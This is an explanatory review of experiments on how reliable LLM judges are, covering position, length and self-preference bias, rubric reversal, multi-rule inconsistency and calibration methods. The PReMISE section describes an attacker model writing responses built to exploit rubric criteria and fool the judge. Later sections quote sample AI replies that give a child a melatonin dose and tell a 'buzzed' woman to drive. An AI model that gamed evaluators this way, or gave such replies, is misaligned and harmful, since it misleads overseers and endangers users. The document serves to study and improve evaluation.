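A judge loses a point whenever it disagrees with the expected verdict, even if it also disagreed before the edit. This explains why unchanged copies score only 37.5% on PERSUADE, where the judge must match a six-level score exactly. Compared with unchanged copies, formatting clearly lowered scores only on HarmBench, while on FORTRESS paraphrasing lowered scores more than formatting did. Most of the tests used only 10 to 16 items per judge, so a score of 60% has a standard error of 12 to 15 points. The results are better evidence that judges have trouble with a six-level scale than that one judge is more robust than another.

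### Position bias, length bias and self-preference

A judge may favor the response in a certain position, the longer response, or the one it wrote. But any of these may also be the better response, so how often each wins doesn't measure bias.

**Position bias** is the easiest bias to separate from quality, because researchers can show each pair in both orders. If the judge chooses the same position both times, the order decided the result. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) calls the share of such pairs the swap-flip rate. When four judges each compared 1,200 pairs without the option of a tie, the rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

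A judge that guessed at random would have a swap-flip rate of 50%, so a high rate alone doesn't prove bias. A guessing judge would choose the first position twice about as often as the second position twice, while a biased judge would not. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports these counts for summaries from SummEval:

| Judge | First position chosen twice | Second position chosen twice |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 |
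| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 |

The direction of position bias may vary with the task or prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini favored the first response on 21 of 29 questions.

If the judge also gives the size of its preference, a swap can separate the effect of position from that of quality. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses a scale from +2 (the first response is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If q is the judge's preference for response X and b is its preference for the first position, then:

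verdict with X first = q + b

verdict with X second = −q + b

The judge's preference for X, q, is half the difference between the verdicts, and its preference for the first position, b, is half their sum. Suppose a judge rates X much better when it comes first (+2) but declares a tie when it comes second (0). Then q and b are both 1, so the judge slightly prefers both X and whatever comes first. The calculation is less accurate near the ends of the scale, because verdicts can't go above +2 or below −2.

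**Length bias** is a preference for a longer response when the extra length adds nothing useful. One way to measure it is to add harmless filler to a response and see whether the verdict changes. Yang and colleagues did this on LLMBar and measured a bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

Without such an experiment, separating the effect of length from that of quality requires an assumption. If longer answers win 70% of comparisons, the judge may favor length or the longer answers may be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparison data alone can't distinguish these explanations. It also tested fifteen judges and found strong length bias in cheap models but none in the leading ones. Similarly, Norman and colleagues found near-zero correlations between length and verdict in their tests of 21 judges.

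A common way to adjust for length is to compare models only on prompts where their answers have similar lengths. On AlpacaEval, three of Ayyagari's judges ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. When Ayyagari used only answers close in length to the reference model's, two of the three judges preferred Opus. The same judges ranked Qwen3-Next-80B above Qwen3-235B, and that result held after the adjustment. Such adjustments can remove a real advantage when answers are longer because they include something the user needs.

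**Self-preference** is a tendency to favor one's own output more than its quality justifies. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) first compared the average scores that ten recent judges gave their own outputs with those they gave others' outputs. GPT-5.5 gave its own 5.78 and others' 4.92, while Grok 4.3 gave its own 3.68 and others' 4.35. GPT-5.5's outputs may have been better and Grok's worse, and the apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for differences in quality.

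Tasks with known answers allow a stricter test, because researchers can see when a judge prefers its own wrong answer. But a question that a model answers incorrectly is probably also hard for it to judge, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines self-preference as how much more often a judge favors its own wrong answer than a similar model's wrong answer. If a judge chooses its own wrong answers 40% of the time and the other model's 36% of the time, its self-preference is 4 percentage points.

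Judges may also favor models from their own family, which *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies separately. If so, a developer can't avoid this bias just by choosing a judge other than the model under test.

### Separating the prompt's effect from the judge's precision

A judge's scores may vary because it is sensitive to the prompt's wording or because it can barely tell good outputs from bad ones. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tries to separate these causes with a model from educational testing. Each output has a hidden quality θ, and the probability that it receives a score of at least k is:

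P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

The threshold βₖ is the quality at which an output has a 50% chance of scoring k or higher. The parameter α measures how sharply the judge distinguishes outputs on either side of that threshold. If α is 2, an output one unit above the threshold for a 4 has an 88% chance of scoring at least 4. If α is 0.5, the chance is only 62%.

The researchers gave each judge four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. Each version has its own α and thresholds, but θ stays the same for a given output. The study then calculates two measures:

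- **Prompt consistency.** For each prompt version, take the outputs that received the same score, calculate the variance of their θ, and average this over the scores. Prompt consistency is the standard deviation of these averages across the four versions, divided by their mean. Lower is better, and the study accepts values up to 0.10.
- **Marginal reliability.** This is the variance of the estimated θ divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty in each estimate. A value of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation reflects differences between outputs and 30% is measurement error.

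When a judge has good marginal reliability but poor prompt consistency, the problem is probably the prompt. Low marginal reliability suggests that the judge can't measure the criterion well with any version of the prompt.

None of the seven judges had acceptable values on every criterion. GPT-4o did well when rating the fluency of summaries, with a prompt consistency of 0.06 and a marginal reliability of 0.90. GPT-4o mini was about as reliable (0.89) but far more sensitive to the prompt (0.60). All seven judges had marginal reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether a line of dialogue was understandable. This criterion used a yes-or-no scale, which carries less information than a scale with more levels. On other dialogue criteria, increasing the scale from three levels to five generally raised marginal reliability, but increasing it to seven did not consistently raise it further.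 More detailed instructions mostly improved prompt consistency.

The measure of prompt consistency doesn't detect a change that shifts every score equally. If a new wording raised every score by one point, the same outputs would still be grouped together, so the variances within each group wouldn't change and the measure would show perfect consistency. A developer who compares scores with a fixed pass mark therefore also needs to check whether rewording changes the average score.

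### Finding unreliable single verdicts

If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking fits all three verdicts. At least one must be wrong, assuming the criterion orders the responses at all. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for such cycles in comparisons of eight summaries for each of 30 news articles. The judges were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Mistral Small 3.1.

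Incoherent choices were rare, with 0.8% to 4.1% of all sets of three summaries forming a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. But a third to a half of the articles had at least one cycle, and on one article 17 of Mistral's 56 sets were cycles, close to the maximum of 20. Cycles can therefore help find articles whose verdicts need checking, though they don't identify which verdict is wrong and may only mean that the summaries are almost equally good. A lack of cycles doesn't show that the verdicts are right, since a judge that always chose the longer summary would never produce one.

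For scores, Gupta and Kumar used conformal prediction, which replaces a single score with a set of plausible human scores. The method compares the judge's scores with human scores on a calibration sample and finds an error margin that covers, say, 90% of the differences. With 99 calibration items, the margin is the 90th smallest difference. If the margin is 1 and the judge gives a new summary a 3, the set is {2, 3, 4}. The set contains the human score at least 90% of the time on average, provided the new items resemble the calibration sample.

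On a five-point scale, the sets contained about 3.0 scores for relevance and 3.9 for coherence. They contained about 4.9 for fluency and factual consistency, so the judge's score ruled out almost none of the five options.

The size of the set is a poor sign of how reliable each verdict is, although Gupta and Kumar also present it as one. For a given judge and criterion, the method uses the same margin for every item, so the size depends only on the judge's score. With a margin of 1, a score of 3 always gives three plausible scores and a score of 5 always gives two, because the scale stops at 5. The size correlated with the judge's actual error at 0.58 over all the data, but at between −0.01 and 0.34 within each criterion. The sets are therefore more useful for deciding which criteria to trust than for choosing which summaries to recheck.

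Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, address single verdicts more directly. Their method, SCUR, estimates how likely a panel's majority verdict is to be wrong, without using reference labels. It first fits a model of how each judge's preferences depend on the item, the judge and the prompt, then predicts each judge's preference from the other judges' responses. An item receives a higher risk score if:

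- the predicted preferences don't clearly favor either response
- individual judges are unsure or differ from the predictions
- swapping the responses or rewording the rubric tends to change the preference

SCUR converts each signal to a percentile and combines them so that one extreme value can raise the overall risk. In one comparison from Chatbot Arena, every judge chose the same response, but their verdict differed from the human label. SCUR gave the verdict a risk of 0.967 because it was unusually sensitive to changes in the judging conditions.

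Across five benchmarks, the panels were wrong on an average of 27% of items. When Ba and colleagues kept only the half with the lowest risk scores, the error rate fell to 14.7%, compared with 17.4% when they chose the half using the uncertainty in the panel's average preference. SCUR also did better than the alternatives on items where at least 80% of the judges agreed. It can still miss an error that every judge makes confidently under all conditions, because none of its signals would then be high.

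### Replacing the judge model

Developers often have to change judges, because providers retire old models and release better ones. Ayyagari's study shows that changing the judge can change how models rank, even when their answers stay the same. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 put about 13 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Even Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on about five. Some of the disagreement may come from the roughly 13% of answers that were cut off at a length limit, since judges may treat these differently. Judges agreed more closely on AlpacaEval, where few answers were cut off.

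Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs, but only 8 held for every judge in every run. In one case, only Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, which could be self-preference or another effect of the cut-off answers. Absolute scores also varied by judge, with an MT-Bench average of 9.58 out of 10 from Gemini and 7.64 from Sonnet 4.6.

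A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared neighboring sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax on four datasets. Of the 18 comparisons, only two showed a statistically reliable improvement, both from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B. On PandaLM, a set of human preferences, Qwen3-32B was about as accurate as Qwen3-1.7B (76.9% and 77.9%).

If a developer changes the judge and the model under test at the same time, either change could raise the score. To separate the two effects, the developer can have the new judge also grade the old model's outputs. Comparing both judges' grades with reference labels shows whether the new judge is more accurate.

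### Why a consistent judge can be consistently wrong

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each score 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers, and the average correlation between any two people's scores was 0.967.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
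| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score relative to people | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

The more repeatable judge was further from the human scores. Both judges are small, old models, and a very weak model wrote the answers, so the figures are weak evidence about current judges. But a stronger judge's verdicts can also be repeatable but flawed. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a video-editing benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro gave the same verdict in 83% to 87% of repeated comparisons, yet strongly favored whichever video came first.

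Repeating a test keeps the model, the prompt and the order of the responses the same, so any bias they cause will appear every time. Swapping the order can expose position bias, but it won't reveal that a judge scores too high or misapplies the criterion. Llama's scores were about 23 points too high on average, and running it a hundred times would only have measured that inflated average more precisely.

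## Experiments on whether judges apply the criterion they are given

A judge that ignores its criterion and scores general quality can still agree well with people. To find out whether a judge applies the criterion in its prompt, researchers change one thing at a time:

- When they change the quality that the criterion names, the score should move.
- When they change a different quality, the score should stay the same.
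- When they reverse the criterion and leave the text alone, the verdict should reverse.

Suppose Brian tells Josh in a chat to buy a Samsung tablet, and a model summarizes the chat as "Brian advised Josh to buy a Samsung tablet." A judge scores the summary for fluency and then, with a new prompt, for factual consistency. Two edits should have these effects:

| Edited summary | Fluency score | Factual consistency score |
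|---|---|---|
| "Brian advise Josh to buying a Samsung tablet." | Falls | Stays the same |
| "Brian advised Josh to buy an Apple tablet." | Stays the same | Falls |

A judge that scored general quality instead of the given criterion would lower all four scores, and a judge that gave every summary a 5 would lower none. Testing one edit under one criterion could miss either fault. Pass-or-fail criteria are the easiest to reverse. For example, the original summary should pass "names the brand Brian recommended" and fail "doesn't name the brand Brian recommended".

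*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) uses the term "distracted evaluation" for cases where an irrelevant feature changes the verdict. *MAWILE* (2026) presents a testing tool that pairs every edit with a statement of how the verdict should change.

It isn't always easy to say whether an edit is relevant to a criterion. Making a sentence more formal, for example, changes its tone but not its accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice overclaiming, and had three people label 478 edited claims without knowing which version was the edit. The annotators confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to make a claim overreach. They couldn't agree on whether two supposedly harmless edits, which only made sentences longer, had changed the claim, so the researchers dropped both.

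### Editing one quality at a time

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether judges apply the criterion they are given, in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* They defined 11 aspects of quality for natural language generation (NLG) and designed 18 kinds of edit, each meant to harm one aspect and any broader aspect that includes it. They used GPT-4 to apply the edits to 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data. Human annotators judged a sample, and their judgments matched the expected effects 94.4% of the time when they had detailed definitions of the aspects.

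These are some of the average drops in GPT-3.5's scores, where faithfulness means agreement with the source:

| Edit | Drop in fluency | Drop in faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb forms | 2.43 | 0.56 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 0.69 |
| Wrong person, product or brand | 1.97 | 2.57 |
| Contradicted fact | 2.80 | 3.49 |

Wrong verb forms lowered the fluency score much more than the faithfulness score, as they should. But contradicting a fact lowered the fluency score even more than wrong verb forms did, although the text was still grammatical. GPT-3.5's scores also barely changed after some edits that should have lowered them. Putting the sentences in the wrong order lowered the coherence score by only 0.15 points, and deleting a sentence lowered the informativeness score by 0.11.

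Hu and colleagues tried five versions of each definition, from a bare term to a detailed description, and got almost the same results. The pattern remained even when they left the criterion out of the prompt, which suggests that the models penalize bad grammar and contradictions by default. Telling the judge to use only the given criterion produced small, unstable improvements.

Using a stronger model didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4 responded more than GPT-3.5 did to irrelevant edits as well as relevant ones. Prometheus, which was trained to score against a user's rubric, did worst and barely distinguished between the aspects. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) used a similar mix of harmful and harmless edits to test judges on reasoning, factual accuracy and instruction following.

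People also let one quality affect their scores for others, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared essay-scoring judges with trained human raters. It measured halo as the correlation remaining between scores for different qualities after a statistical model accounted for the essay's overall level. The judges' correlations averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. Correlations for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the researchers fitted the model to human scores alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when they fitted it to human and judge scores together. Because this change reversed the comparison, a high correlation between a judge's scores doesn't show that it confuses criteria more than people do.

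More recent judges still miss many relevant edits. In the overclaiming study, the share they caught ranged from 9.3% for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Every judge was better at detecting that a claim had been broadened than that it had been made more confident. On average, the judges caught 44.5% of edits that extended a claim to another field but only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge, such as changing "may improve" to "improves". Most of the seven judges are small and inexpensive, so the leading models might do better.

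### Reversing the answer or the criterion

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, used criteria from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations for which clinicians wrote the criteria. For each of 500 conversations they picked one criterion, and Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy it and another to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B then judged both answers. On the 493 usable pairs, its verdicts were:

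| Verdicts on the two answers | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Right about both | 186 (37.7%) |
| Wrong about both | 88 (17.8%) |
| "Satisfied" both times | 107 (21.7%) |
| "Violated" both times | 112 (22.7%) |

Guessing at random would put about 25% of pairs in each row. The counts show that the judge assessed 59% of the answers written to satisfy the criterion correctly, and 60% of those written to violate it. If its errors on the two answers were unrelated, it would be right on both in 36% of pairs, which is close to the actual figure. The result mainly shows that the judge was inaccurate, and is weak evidence that it tends to repeat its first verdict when the answer changes.

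The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, but they accept that some of the errors may also be due to answers that Mistral constructed badly. If Mistral failed to write an answer that violated the criterion, a correct verdict would count as a mistake.

In a second experiment, the answers stayed the same and Mistral reversed the criterion. Qwen's verdict reversed in 16.8% of 1,000 cases when Gemma 7B had written the answers, and in 32.2% when Llama 3.1 8B had written them. Bagaria and colleagues take the low reversal rates as a sign that the judge is insensitive to the criterion, but an answer can violate both the original criterion and the reversed one. For example, an answer that only suggests drinking water violates both "tells the patient to see a doctor today" and "tells the patient not to see a doctor today", so a judge that says "violated" both times is right.

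This could explain most of the failures. Qwen returned "violated" for both versions in 82.4% of the Gemma cases and 64.7% of the Llama cases. It returned "satisfied" for both, which is a clearer contradiction, in only 0.8% of the Gemma cases and 3.1% of the Llama cases. A fairer test would use an exact negation ("does not tell the patient to see a doctor today"), because every answer would then satisfy exactly one of the two versions. Otherwise, the researchers need a reference label for each answer under each version.

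Bagaria and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict Qwen's verdict from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the answer. Its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, depending on which model wrote the answers. The researchers suggest that the wording of a criterion may influence the judge.

A simpler explanation is that some criteria are harder to satisfy than others. Few answers from a small model will name the correct starting dose of a drug, but most will be polite. A classifier that learned which criteria are hard could also predict a perfect judge's verdicts. In the study, criteria that the judge marked as violated were longer on average, and a long criterion often contains more requirements. Training the same classifier on human verdicts would help separate the two explanations. If it predicted the judge's verdicts much better than the human ones, the wording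 would be a more likely cause.

All the verdicts came from one 7-billion-parameter judge, an old model by current standards, so the experiments are more useful as a design for testing judges than as an estimate of how often current judges fail.

### Reversing only the numbers

A rubric's numbers are labels for its descriptions. If "5 = excellent" becomes "1 = excellent" and the other levels change to match, a judge that follows the descriptions should give a 2 where it used to give a 4. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven judges in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*. They subtracted each score given under the reversed rubric from 6 to put it back on the original scale, then compared the result with the score given under the normal rubric.

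Judges sometimes disagree with themselves even when nothing has changed, so the researchers also ran the normal version twice. The cost of reversing the scale is the agreement between the two normal runs minus the agreement between a normal run and a reversed one. Here are the results for four of the judges on summaries from SummEval:

| Judge | Agreement, normal scale twice | Agreement, normal and reversed | Cost of reversing |
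|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78% | 71% | 8 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% | 25 points |

GPT-5.4 and Gemma have similar values in the middle column, but reversing the scale affected Gemma about four times as much. Across five benchmarks, the loss exceeded two points in 30 of 35 judge-benchmark pairs.

On SummEval, six of the seven judges were least affected on factual consistency, which they could check against the article, and most affected on coherence or relevance. For GPT-5.4, factual consistency was the most affected criterion. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge relies less on the numbers when it has something definite to check, though they note that this doesn't explain all of their results.

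Most developers use scales on which higher is better, and a judge that is confused by reversed scales may still apply the usual ones correctly. However, the average of the normal and reversed scores agreed better with human ratings than the normal score alone in 13 of 14 cases, so the normal scores apparently had room for improvement. Averaging, which requires a second run, also raised accuracy in 17 of 21 tests on response pairs, but some of that gain may come from breaking ties.

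### Checking single criteria against reference labels

Editing responses tests whether a judge's verdict changes when it should. Measuring how often verdicts on unedited responses are correct requires reference labels for individual criteria. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin et al., 2026) provides 3,486 of these labels, each for an instruction, a real model's response and one criterion, such as a length limit or a required tone. The judge must decide whether the response satisfies the criterion.

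The researchers started with 20,685 criteria that people had written or checked, and used LLMs to label them:

1. Four judges graded each response against its full list of criteria. The researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. The four judges reconsidered the remaining criteria one at a time and gave reasons. If they now agreed, the item went into the easy set (2,034 items).
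3. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' reasons and decided the remaining cases. If they agreed, the item went into the hard set (1,452 items). If not, the researchers discarded it.

These are some of the results on the hard set, where guessing gives 50%:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|
| o3 | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6% |
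| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% |

GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easy set. Its 44% error rate on the hard set is worrying because many benchmarks have used it to check criteria like these. But the hard set contains only criteria on which capable judges disagreed twice, so GPT-4o's error rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

o3's first place means little because o3 helped decide the labels. Two people checked 160 items from the whole benchmark and agreed with 85.0% of the labels, so a judge that always agreed with these two people would score about 85%. As a rough guide, if 15% of the labels are wrong and their errors are unrelated to the judge's, a measured accuracy of 83% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 97%, and 56% corresponds to about 59%. The benchmark can therefore separate weak judges from strong ones, but it can't reliably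 rank the strongest.

Letting the judge reason before its verdict raised GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 82.2% and Qwen2.5-32B's from 69.0% to 77.4% on a mixture of easy and hard items. Accuracy also varied with the kind of criterion. GPT-4o judged 79.0% of criteria on style and tone correctly but only 61.3% of those on the order of items in a response, while gpt-oss-120B judged 94.7% of the order criteria correctly. A short program could check some requirements on order or length more reliably than a judge.

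*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples of errors by newer judges. One criterion required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed English output because the user's prompt was in English, replacing the criterion with the sensible general rule that output should match the prompt's language. Another criterion required a coding agent to merge similar software tests. The agent merged only some of them, but GPT-5.4 counted this as full compliance and overlooked the remaining repetitive tests.

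### Fixing the interpretation before scoring

A judge that rereads a rubric for every text may interpret it differently each time. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a three-stage method meant to prevent this without retraining the judge.

An LLM first turns the rubric into a checklist, with rules about what counts as evidence for each item. The software then locks the checklist and uses it for every text.

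In the second stage, the judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2) and cites evidence from the text. A program checks that the evidence follows the rules. The marks are then converted into a score for each trait, such as organization. If a trait has three items with marks of 2, 1 and 1, the text earns 4 of 6 points, or 67%. On a scale from 1 to 6, that is 1 + 0.67 × 5 = 4.33, which rounds to 4.

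The third stage adjusts for judges that are stricter or more lenient than human raters. The software fits a regression on 200 texts with human scores, predicting the human score from the trait scores and other signals, such as the judge's uncertainty. It then matches the predictions to the distribution of human scores. For example, a text whose predicted score is higher than 80% of the others receives the human score at the 80th percentile.

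Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which an error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one. RULERS had the highest agreement in 14 of the 16 combinations of four datasets and four models. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini. "Direct" means the judge read the rubric and gave one score, and "direct, calibrated" applies the third stage of RULERS to that score.

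| Dataset | Direct | Direct, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (student essays) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| DREsS (English learners' essays) | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| WebNLG (text written from data) | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |
| SummHF (summaries) | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |

RULERS clearly did better than calibration alone on essays. Its advantage on summaries was within the margin of error, and with only 100 calibration texts, the calibrated direct score did better on summaries (0.374 to 0.339).

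It is less clear that fixed criteria and quoted evidence produced the gains, because the regression used several numbers from RULERS but only one from the direct judge. Removing the locked checklist lowered agreement on ASAP essays from 0.708 to 0.677, and removing the evidence lowered it to 0.683, but both results have standard errors of at least 0.04. Agreement stayed fairly stable when Hong and colleagues reordered and paraphrased the rubric.

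High agreement with overall human scores also doesn't show that the judge applied each criterion correctly, because the regression can learn which combinations of marks predict a high score even if some marks are wrong. Checking quotations helps people audit the marks, but a quoted sentence can appear in the essay without supporting the judge's decision. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models, so newer judges may gain less from this much structure.

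### Testing the rubric as a measuring instrument

RULERS takes the user's rubric as given, so it will apply a bad one consistently. If a rubric only requires answers to be "helpful, factual, and clear", a judge may give a high score to a fluent answer with a made-up 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that a judge with a different rubric is a different measuring instrument and needs its own test.

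PReMISE tests general rubrics, which developers reuse for many prompts. It examines four properties:

- **Structure:** whether each criterion covers one behavior, has a clear scope and describes something a judge can observe.
- **Reliability:** whether verdicts agree between judges, between runs and between paraphrases of the rubric.
- **Preference fit:** whether the rubric applies to the prompts and helps a judge predict which response people prefer.
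- **Robustness:** whether a response can earn a high score while violating the intention behind a criterion.

To test robustness, one model reads a criterion and writes a response designed to exploit it. The judge scores the response from 0 to 10. A third model, which isn't given the judge's score, decides whether the response is a real exploit. The fool rate is the share of attempts that score at least 7 and that the third model confirms as exploits.

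Roy and colleagues compared their rubrics with those from five earlier methods. AgentEval writes criteria from a description of the task, while Inverse CAI and Auto-Rubric derive them from human preferences. PReMISE also derives criteria from preferences and can then repair them in two ways. One keeps only criteria on which the preferred response usually scores higher. The other rewrites criteria to block exploits, for example by capping the score when a response has a certain fault.

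| Rubrics | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Fool rate | Accuracy on human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, unrepaired | 0.531 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, selected for preferences | 0.499 | 43.2% | 68.6% |
| PReMISE, rewritten against exploits | 0.519 | 36.0% | 64.9% |

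No set of rubrics was best on every measure. Judges using Inverse CAI's rubrics agreed with each other fairly well, but more than half of the attacks fooled them. Judges using Auto-Rubric's rubrics agreed much less but were harder to fool.

Each repair improved the measure it targeted. Selecting criteria raised accuracy on preferences by 3.6 points, only enough for PReMISE to match the best earlier rubrics. For Qwen3-32B, one of the three judges, accuracy was still lower than with no rubric. Rewriting the criteria cut the fool rate by 10.4 points with little loss of agreement, but did not improve accuracy on preferences.

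The fool rates are approximate because human annotators agreed with only 72.7% of the exploits that the third model confirmed. If that share was the same before and after the rewriting, the real rates would be about 34% and 26%. The rates also depend on the attacker, because a stronger one might find exploits that this one missed.

A rubric with clear criteria can still leave the overall verdict open. If one response is more complete and the other is more concise, the verdict depends on which quality matters more, and the rubric may not specify that. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that judges often pick a winner anyway.

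## Experiments on judging several criteria at once

When a rubric has ten criteria, a developer can ask the judge about each one in a separate call or about all ten in a single call. Separate calls cost more because the judge must process the response again each time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* still uses separate calls by default to avoid the halo effect, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also calls its judge once per rubric item. A single call is attractive when the rubric is long or the judge supplies rewards during training.

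Judging criteria separately and judging them together should give the same results if each verdict depends only on the response and the criterion. Suppose a response must follow three rules, and breaking any one counts as breaking the set. A judge that finds a violation when it checks one rule alone should also find one when it checks all three together. If it doesn't, one of its two answers is wrong, unless the rules affect one another's meaning.

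### Multi-rule inconsistency

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges this way: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma 4 31B, Olmo 3 32B and Muse Glimmer 30B. Most are recent, but none is among the most capable models.

The rules came from OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. The researchers reduced it to 57 one-line rules, such as "Do not lie" and "Be warm", and left out their order of priority. The judges applied the rules to 500 exchanges between users and AI models. Some were ordinary chats, and others came from collections of difficult cases and strange model behavior. Each judge evaluated every exchange five times with the whole set of rules and five times with each rule alone.

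A judge could say that a response broke the rules (scored 1), that it didn't (0), or that it was unsure (½). Its verdicts on an exchange are inconsistent if:

whole-set verdict ≠ highest single-rule verdict

For example, if the single-rule verdicts are "no", "unsure" and "no", the whole-set verdict should be "unsure". The inconsistency rate is the share of exchanges that fail this test.

The rate was roughly 10% to 30% with two randomly chosen rules and 40% to 80% with all 57, depending on the judge. The judges were almost always more lenient when they saw the whole set. Seeing the other rules significantly changed how often a judge found a violation for 37 to 45 of the 57 rules, depending on the judge. Many of the largest changes were for rules about style, such as "Be concise and conversational". But judges also became more lenient about "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", which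 the Model Spec doesn't allow users or developers to override.

Some of the increase in inconsistency with the number of rules comes from how it is measured. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of its single-rule checks, and these errors are independent, it will report at least one violation in 2% of flawless responses with two rules and in 44% with 57. With 57 rules, a correct verdict on the whole set would then count as inconsistent for 44% of flawless responses. These accumulated errors don't explain the 10% to 30% inconsistency with only two rules. They also don't explain why a judge finds fewer violations of a given rule when it sees the others, or show which of the two verdicts is right.

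### How a violation disappears

In one exchange, a tired parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old and wants a simple answer without a lecture about consulting doctors. The AI replies that short-term use is generally considered safe, gives a dose, and says it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. The first of the 57 rules is "Provide information without giving regulated advice".

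When Claude Haiku 5.5 saw only this rule, it found a violation. Its reasoning, which is available only as a summary, was that the dose and the personal recommendation went beyond general information. When it saw all 57 rules, it considered the same points and noticed that the reply didn't suggest asking a pediatrician. But it concluded, "I don't see major violations here", before checking the rules one by one, and then found no violations. The judge seems to have raised its threshold from any violation to a major one.

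An inconsistency like this could arise because the judge detects the violation but fails to account for it in the overall verdict, or because it judges the rule itself differently when other rules are present. To separate these explanations, Liao and colleagues made the judges write a verdict on every rule before the overall one. The overall verdict almost always matched these rule verdicts, so the judges could combine verdicts correctly. It often conflicted with the verdicts the judges gave when each rule had its own call, which means that the other rules had changed how the judges applied each rule.

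One possible reason is that a judge produces less reasoning about each rule when it has many to check. In another exchange, a woman who feels "a bit buzzed" asks whether she should take over driving from her drunker husband, and the AI tells her to do so immediately. When GPT-OSS-120B had only the rule about encouraging illegal behavior to check, it reasoned at length and decided that the reply did encourage it. With the whole set of rules, it dismissed this one in two short sentences. Gemma wrote about 1,600 tokens of reasoning on average when judging all 57 rules, or about 28 per rule.

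### Three remedies

Liao and colleagues first tried changing the prompt. One version asked whether the response broke any rule, another encouraged the judge to consider each rule, and a third required a written verdict on every rule. Requiring written verdicts reduced inconsistency for Olmo, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna but increased it for Muse Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5, so a developer would have to test this prompt on each judge.

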